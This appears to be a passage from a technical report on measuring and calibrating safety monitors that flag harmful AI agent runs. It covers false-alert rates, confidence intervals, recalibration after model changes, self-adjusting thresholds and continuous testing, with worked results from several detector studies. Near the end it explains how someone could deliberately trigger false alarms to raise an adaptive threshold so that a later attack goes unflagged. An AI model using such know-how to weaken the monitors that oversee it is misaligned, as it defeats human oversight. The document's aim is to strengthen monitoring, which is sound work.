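StaticGuard flagged 86% of the bad runs, but in most of them it went off on harmless code before anything harmful had happened. Its early intervention rate was 23%, close to the 24% that Felicia and colleagues give for flags at random steps. That baseline may be a little low, since a four-step window covers about 30% of a run of average length. The clean runs are another reason not to treat the 86% as evidence of skill. A detector that flags 78% of clean runs would flag about 78% of bad ones without any skill, just as a detector that is always in warning catches every seizure.

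The first-flag rule gives a detector no credit for an alert at the right moment if it has already alerted too early. This makes sense if the first alert stops the run. If each alert only blocks one action, the later alert would still have prevented the harm, so it should count.

An early alert may not always be false. In StepShield it nearly always is, because the researchers told the model that wrote each bad run at which step to turn harmful, and checked that the earlier steps contained no violation. But a real agent might look up a password ten steps before misusing it. Huang and colleagues' detector is designed to raise an alert at that point, since it predicts failure several steps ahead, yet the alert would earn no credit in StepShield.

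Whether the company counts an early alert as false should depend on what the reviewer does. An alert 35 steps before the harm achieves nothing if the reviewer reads the run so far, finds nothing and closes the case, but it may prevent the harm if it keeps the run under observation until the end. The company could, for example, accept alerts up to ten steps before the harmful step, and shuffle the alerts to check how often they would meet that rule by chance.

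The length of the window after the harmful step also affects the results. On a larger set of runs, LLMJudge's early intervention rate rose from 34% with a one-step window to 59% with three steps and 91% with ten. StaticGuard's rose from 11% to 26% and 58%, so LLMJudge stayed ahead. But these runs average fewer than 13 steps, and a ten-step window reaches the end of most of them. Even a three-step window can be too long. StepShield's detectors see each action before the agent carries it out, so a flag at the harmful step can still prevent a database from being deleted, but a flag one step later can't.

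### Alerts at the last step

If the harmful step is the last one, StepShield gives full credit for a flag at that step. This is reasonable when the detector can block the step before the agent carries it out. If the company's detector scores a step only afterward, an alert at the last step comes too late to help, and the company should count the event as missed.

In a clean run, someone still has to review a last-step alert, so it counts as a false alert. The company could avoid these alerts by switching the detector off for the last step, if it knows in advance which step that is. It should then also leave that step out of the calibration runs. Without it, each run's highest score will be the same or lower, so the threshold may be lower and the detector may catch more bad runs in time.

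### Risky runs that end well

Sometimes an alert is justified but nothing bad happens. For example, an agent might try to send customer data to an attacker's server that is offline. Similarly, Costa and colleagues attribute some false seizure alarms to periods when the brain is highly susceptible to a seizure but none fully develops.

Whether the alert on this agent is false depends on how the company defines the event. For a safety monitor, it is better to define the event as attempted harm than as actual harm, because whether the server is offline has nothing to do with how well the detector works.

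The company shouldn't decide which runs were near misses by looking only at the runs that set off an alert. Suppose reviewers reread 100 false alerts and reclassify 20 of them as near misses. The false-alert rate falls from 1.0% to 0.8%, but nobody has looked for near misses among the 9,890 clean runs without an alert, and the detector may have missed many more than 20. Reviewers should label a random sample of runs without knowing which ones the detector flagged.

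When an alert stops a run, nobody can see how the run would have ended. Even if the run looked harmless, the alert may have prevented a disaster. To measure the false-alert rate, the company needs some runs in which the detector records alerts without stopping the run, ideally in a test environment where a bad run can do no damage.

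## Does the chosen rate hold on new data?

A detector can exceed its false-alert budget on new data by chance or because the data have changed. Gao, for example, set a threshold for detecting planted instructions that was meant to give 10% false alerts, but it gave 20%. To judge such a result, we need to distinguish between the budget, the detector's true rate over all clean runs (including future ones), and its observed rate on the clean runs in the test set.

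Suppose the company's budget is 1% and the detector's true rate, which is unknown, is 0.85%. In a test on 1,000 clean runs, the detector has about a 15% chance of flagging 12 or more. The observed rate would then be at least 1.2%, even though the true rate is within budget.

The binomial interval gives the range of true rates that fit an observed one. If x of n clean runs set off an alert, the upper end of the 95% interval is the rate p at which x or fewer alerts would have only a 2.5% chance:

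Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j) = 0.025, summed over j from 0 to x.

The lower end of the interval is the false-alert rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of getting at least as many alerts as were observed. For 12 alerts in 1,000 runs, the interval is 0.6% to 2.1%, which is too wide to tell whether the detector exceeds its chosen rate. For 120 alerts in 10,000 runs, the interval is 1.0% to 1.4%, and the detector probably exceeds its chosen rate.

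### No false alerts at all

Even if none of the n clean runs sets off an alert, the true false-alert rate, p, may be above zero. The chance of seeing no alerts is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This gives the rule of three, which says that with no false alerts in n clean runs, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

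To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.1%, the company therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs without a false alert, which takes about seven hours. A detector with a true rate of 0.05%, half the budget, has only a 22% chance of passing this test. If there is one false alert, the company needs about 4,700 clean runs in total, and if there are four, it needs about 9,200. One day's 9,990 clean runs can therefore include at most four false alerts, though a rate of exactly 0.1% would produce about ten on average.

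### Steps are not separate cases

Each of the company's runs has 50 steps, so 1,000 clean runs contain 50,000 steps. These steps are not independent, so 50,000 is the wrong sample size for the formula. If the detector alerts at 500 of them, its alert rate is 1% per step. Treating the steps as independent would give a 95% interval of 0.91% to 1.09%.

But suppose all 500 alerts came from 10 runs in which the detector alerted at every step. Then the company has effectively observed 10 events, and another sample might easily have contained 5 or 18. The correct interval is 0.5% to 1.8%, almost eight times as wide.

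In general, n steps from runs of m steps each contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent steps, where ρ is the correlation between alerts at different steps of the same run. In this example ρ is 1, so the 50,000 steps are worth 1,000. With a correlation of only 0.1, they would be worth about 8,500.

The company doesn't have to estimate ρ. It can resample whole runs instead, a method known as the cluster bootstrap:

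1. Draw 1,000 runs at random from the 1,000 clean test runs, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the steps of every run drawn, and calculate the false-alert rate per step.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If agents attempt the same task several times, the company should resample whole tasks, keeping each task's attempts together. *CURA* does this 10,000 times for the intervals around its AUCs. The method fails when there are no false alerts, because every resample gives a rate of zero. The company can then apply the rule of three to the number of runs, or to the number of tasks if attempts at the same task tend to give the same result.

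### PrefixGuard on four benchmarks

Huang and colleagues tested PrefixGuard on runs from WebArena (website tasks), τ²-Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (varied tasks for agents with prepared skills) and TerminalBench (command-line work). For each benchmark and each horizon H, they trained three detectors that differed only in their random seed. They set the thresholds with the split-conformal rule, using the highest score of each successful calibration run and a budget of 10%.

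These are the averages over the three seeds for the shortest horizon and for detectors that predict failure at any later time (H = ∞):

| Benchmark | Clean test runs | H | Observed false-alert rate | Failures caught | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 135 | 3 | 7.4% | 51% | 4% |
| WebArena | 135 | ∞ | 9.1% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | 718 | 3 | 12.3% | 99.7% | 17% |
| τ²-Bench | 718 | ∞ | 10.8% | 88% | 55% |
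| SkillsBench | 301 | 3 | 9.0% | 74% | 6% |
| SkillsBench | 301 | ∞ | 10.1% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 1,122 | 3 | 9.5% | 96% | 22% |
| TerminalBench | 1,122 | ∞ | 10.9% | 88% | 62% |

The lead is the share of the run remaining at the first alert, averaged over all failed runs. Failed runs that the detector missed count as zero. On WebArena, where runs average nine steps, a lead of 4% is well under one step. The detectors with H = ∞ gave much earlier warnings on every benchmark, but they also raised more false alerts on three of the four.

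In the September 2026 version of the paper, the observed rate across all horizons was 7% to 9% on WebArena and 11% to 13% on τ²-Bench. The first version, from May, gave different results, which are still on Huang and colleagues' project page. In that version, τ²-Bench was under the budget at 8.9%, and SkillsBench was slightly over it at 10.5%.

On τ²-Bench, all 18 detectors (six horizons with three seeds each) had false-alert rates above the 10% budget. These results are closer to one piece of evidence than to 18, because every detector was calibrated on one set of 718 clean runs and tested on another set of 718. If the calibration set happened to contain fewer odd-looking clean runs than the test set, all 18 thresholds would be too low. Changing the seed changes the detector but doesn't draw new runs. If the detectors were independent and each had an even chance of exceeding the budget,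 the odds against all 18 doing so would be about 260,000 to 1, but the shared data means this figure overstates the evidence.

The split-conformal guarantee applies to the average false-alert rate over possible calibration sets, so a high rate from one set can't refute it. With 718 runs in each set, a team that applies the method correctly will observe a rate of 12.3% or more in up to 8% of splits. It will observe 13.1% or more, the highest average at any horizon, in about 3%. Rates this high are unusual, but less so for the worst of four benchmarks.

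An operator who used the detector with an observed rate of 13.1% would probably get false alerts on more than 10% of such runs, because the binomial interval for that rate goes from about 11% to 16%. The binomial rule would have been safer, leaving 58 calibration runs above the threshold instead of 70, for an expected rate of 8.2%.

Users might see higher false-alert rates than Huang and colleagues observed, for two reasons. The evaluation counts an alert only if it comes before the last step, so the share of clean runs with any alert could be higher. Every task in the test set also appears in the training set, and Huang and colleagues note that they haven't measured performance on unseen tasks or agents.

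Testing a guarantee properly requires splitting the data many times. *CURA* reports such a test on 290 successful runs of an agent that operates a desktop computer, using a threshold rule that, like the binomial rule, allows a 5% chance of exceeding the budget. Across 200 random splits, the observed rate exceeded a 5% budget in 2.0% of splits, a 10% budget in 4.5%, and a 20% budget in 6.5%. These results roughly match the guarantee. But all the splits reuse the same 290 runs, so they can't show what would happen under new conditions.

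A programming error can also push false alerts above the chosen rate. Huang and colleagues tried a simpler kind of detector with only a few possible scores, so many clean runs tied at the threshold. Their software set the threshold slightly above the tied score, but a less precise number format rounded it back down, and the tied runs set off alerts. After they corrected this, 25 of the 48 detectors of this kind never alerted.

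### When conditions change

If future clean runs follow a different distribution from the calibration runs, exchangeability fails, and no amount of calibration data can guarantee that the false-alert rate stays within budget. The company could cause such a change by updating the agent's model.

In *CURA*, one component of the agent plans the task and another carries it out on the screen. With a false-alarm budget of 10%, the monitor raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs and caught 42% of failures, a median of 31 steps before the end of the run. When a stronger model replaced the planner, the false-alarm rate at the same threshold tripled, which would put it at about 20% if it started from 6.6%. The monitor's AUC also fell from 0.83 to 0.72.

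The new planner may not be the only cause of the tripled false-alert rate. *CURA* describes using the planner from the start on tasks that the original agent had failed, and it solved 23 of them. If the tripled rate comes from those runs, it was measured on only 23 clean runs, all of unusually hard tasks. An agent that succeeds at a hard task may use more steps and change its approach more often, and both make this monitor more likely to raise an alert. The result still shows that a threshold can exceed its chosen false-alert rate after a change that improves the agent.

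Longer runs also raise the false-alert rate because they give the detector more chances to alert. The company can watch for this without labels by tracking run length.

### Errors in the labels

Measuring a false-alert rate requires deciding which runs were clean. If bad runs in the test set are labelled clean, correct alerts on them count as false. Huang and colleagues' 265 "successful" retail runs include 21 that broke rules. A detector that flagged exactly those 21 would have an observed false-alert rate of 7.9%, even though every alert was justified.

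Such errors matter most when the false-alert budget is tight. Suppose the company's checks miss 5 of the 10 bad runs a day, and the detector flags 4 of those 5. Those four alerts would be wrongly counted as false. They would hardly matter at a 1% budget, which allows about 100 false alerts a day, but they would use up half of a 0.08% budget, which allows only eight.

The opposite error is harder to notice. Suppose the company's checks wrongly mark 100 of the 9,990 clean runs as bad because they look odd, and these 100 also have the highest scores. The calibration set will lack the runs most likely to set off false alerts. A threshold that flags 1% of the remaining 9,890 runs would also flag all 100 missing runs, so the true false-alert rate is about 2%. The company won't see this in the test set if the same checks labelled it, because the same kind of run will be missing there too. To find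 the error, the company would have to relabel a random sample by hand, including runs that the checks marked as bad.

### A high rate in one group of tasks

An overall false-alert rate is an average over all kinds of task. Suppose a tenth of the company's clean runs are research tasks, and the detector flags 6% of those but only 0.44% of the rest. The overall rate is 1.0%, as promised, but 60 of the 100 false alerts a day come from research tasks. A customer who orders only research tasks gets six times the promised rate.

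*CURA* gives false-alarm rates for ten kinds of desktop task. The 95% intervals below follow from the counts:

| Task | False alarms / clean runs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several applications | 7 / 65 | 10.8% | 4% to 21% |
| Documents | 2 / 20 | 10.0% | 1% to 32% |
| Spreadsheets | 3 / 37 | 8.1% | 2% to 22% |
| Web browser | 1 / 37 | 2.7% | 0.1% to 14% |
| Image editor | 0 / 20 | 0% | 0% to 17% |
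| All ten kinds | 19 / 290 | 6.6% | 4% to 10% |

The rate for tasks with several applications is over the 10% budget, while the overall rate is well under it. However, all the intervals overlap, so the differences could be chance. Among ten groups, the highest rate may look bad even if the groups are the same.

The company could avoid the problem by giving each group its own threshold and its own budget of 1%. The binomial rule requires at least 299 clean runs from every group, or 5,980 for 20 groups. Each threshold would still have up to a 5% chance of exceeding its budget, so on average one of the 20 might. To be 95% sure that all 20 stay within budget, the company has to lower that chance to 0.25% per group, which takes 597 clean runs from each, or about 12,000 in total. Collecting them takes little more than a day if the groups are equally common. But a group with only 10 clean runs a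 day would need two months, or almost two years if the budget were 0.1%.

Setting a separate threshold for each group takes many clean runs. At a 10% budget, the binomial rule needs 29 per group, and only four of *CURA*'s ten groups have that many, even if every clean run is used for calibration. A sensible compromise is to set separate thresholds for a few large groups that the company chose in advance, combine the small ones, and report the rate with its interval for each.

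### Recalibration

When conditions change, the simplest remedy is to collect new clean runs and reset the threshold by the same rule, which requires no failed runs. *CURA* recommends this for every new regime. The company could do it with one day's runs each time it updates its agent.

Recalibrating restores the false-alert rate but may lower the detection rate. Take Tong and colleagues' bell curves again, where a detector with 1% false alerts catches 37% of events. If the clean scores rise until 3% of them exceed the threshold, and the event scores don't change, raising the threshold to return to 1% false alerts reduces detection to 22%. After recalibrating, the company has to measure the detection rate again. If it has fallen too far, the detector needs retraining.

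Recalibration can also hide a real problem. If an update makes the agent misbehave in a way that the company's checks miss, the company will include that behaviour in the new calibration set as clean data, and the threshold will rise too high to flag it.

### A threshold that adjusts itself

Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, tested a monitor for robots that keeps learning after deployment. After each attempt at a task, it uses the outcome to refit the last layer of its neural network. It also moves its threshold τ, but only if the attempt succeeded:

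τ ← τ + η × (1 − α) after a false alarm, and τ ← τ − η × α after a success without an alarm.

With α = 10% and η = 0.05, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one success in ten sets off an alarm.

This rule limits the long-run false-alarm rate without any assumption about how the data change. After N successes, the threshold has moved by η × (false alarms − αN). Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the threshold can't go far outside that range: above 1 there are no alarms and it falls, and below 0 every success sets off an alarm and it rises. It can therefore have moved by at most 1 + η, and dividing by ηN shows that the false-alarm rate is within

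(1 + η) / (ηN)

of α. With η = 0.05, this is 21/N, or about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes. After 100 successes it is 21 points, which is useless for a budget of 10%. The limit also applies only to the whole period, so a quiet month can offset a terrible week.

Jadhav and colleagues tested this in a simulator, where they dimmed the light, recoloured objects, moved the camera or wore down the robot's grip without telling the monitor. Its false-alarm rate was 8.2% to 8.9% across the sets of tasks. An earlier robot monitor with a fixed threshold had rates between 8.2% and 23.2%. This comparison doesn't isolate the threshold, because the two monitors also compute different scores. (The monitor that Jadhav and colleagues call "frozen" has a fixed score, but its threshold moves too.)

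When the light and the objects changed together, the updating monitor's false-alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37%. The robot failed 45% to 78% of its attempts in those conditions, so a block of 60 attempts contained as few as 13 successes, too few for the threshold to adjust enough.

Restricting the updates to successes was essential. When Jadhav and colleagues updated the threshold after every attempt on one set of tasks, correct alarms also raised it. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29% of failures instead of 94%.

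They also replayed 434 recorded runs of real robots, but this did not test whether the false-alarm rate holds. Each sequence began with 15 runs, 10 for training and 5 for calibration. The rank rule needs at least nine successes for a 10% budget, more than five calibration runs can provide, so they set the target at 50% and reported no false-alarm rate for these runs. After a change of task or robot software, refitting the score made it better at ranking failures above successes, with an average AUC of 0.66 compared with 0.54 for the frozen score. Before any change, refitting made the ranking worse (0.56 compared with 0.62).

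The company would have trouble using this rule if alerts stopped its runs. It would never learn that a stopped run was clean, so the threshold would never rise. Each clean run that finished without an alert would lower the threshold slightly, and the detector would stop more and more runs.

### Testing the rate continuously

Another option is to leave the threshold alone and watch whether it still meets the budget. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, do this with the gambler from the section on rates per step. The gambler now bets that the false-alert rate is over the budget. After each clean run, the money is multiplied by

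1 + λ(z − α),

where z is 1 if the run set off an alert and 0 if not, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the true rate never exceeds α, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever growing from $1 to $20, however long the test runs.

With a budget of 1% and λ = 2.02, each false alert triples the gambler's money and each clean run without an alert reduces it by 2%. If the true rate rose to 3%, the gambler would reach $20 after about 250 clean runs on average. The company gets that many in a little over half an hour, though it would also have to learn their outcomes that quickly. If the true rate were only 1.2%, the gambler would need about 16,000 clean runs, even with the best choice of λ.

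The test also becomes slow to detect a change after a long period under good conditions, because the gambler has lost almost all the money by then. After one day at a false-alert rate of exactly 1%, the test in the example above would need about 7,200 clean runs to detect a tripled rate. The company could restart the test every morning and report a problem only when the gambler reaches $1,000. That would give at most about one false report every three years, and the test would still detect a tripled rate after about 550 clean runs.

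Timans and colleagues point out that a simple version of this test adds up the losses beyond the allowed level, as a self-adjusting threshold does, but uses the total to check whether the threshold has failed rather than to move it. They can run the test on many candidate thresholds at once, but the guarantee covers each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover someone who keeps switching to whichever one still looks good.

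### Is a moving threshold still fixed in advance?

Choosing a false-alert rate before the evaluation stops people from picking whatever makes their detector look good. Adjusting the threshold during the evaluation can still meet that goal if the update rule is written in advance. Jadhav and colleagues fixed α, η and the starting rule before their tests and logged every score before using the outcome of that attempt, so they had no threshold to choose after seeing the results.

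The objection is stronger if the company sets a new threshold each time the false-alert rate looks bad and then reports the rate on the same runs, because it is choosing the threshold on the test set again. It should write down beforehand what triggers a recalibration, and measure each new threshold's false-alert rate only on later runs.

Other people can also influence a self-adjusting threshold. With Jadhav and colleagues' settings, ten false alarms in a row raise the threshold by 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who could submit harmless but odd-looking tasks might deliberately trigger false alarms so that the detector misses a later attack.

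For the company, a threshold that stays fixed between recalibrations seems better. The company should recalibrate when it changes the agent's model or tools, or when the continuous test detects a problem, and keep the 1% budget each time. A self-adjusting threshold is better for something like a robot on a workbench, where the outcome is known within a minute, nobody is trying to fool the monitor, and conditions change too often to collect a new calibration set each time.
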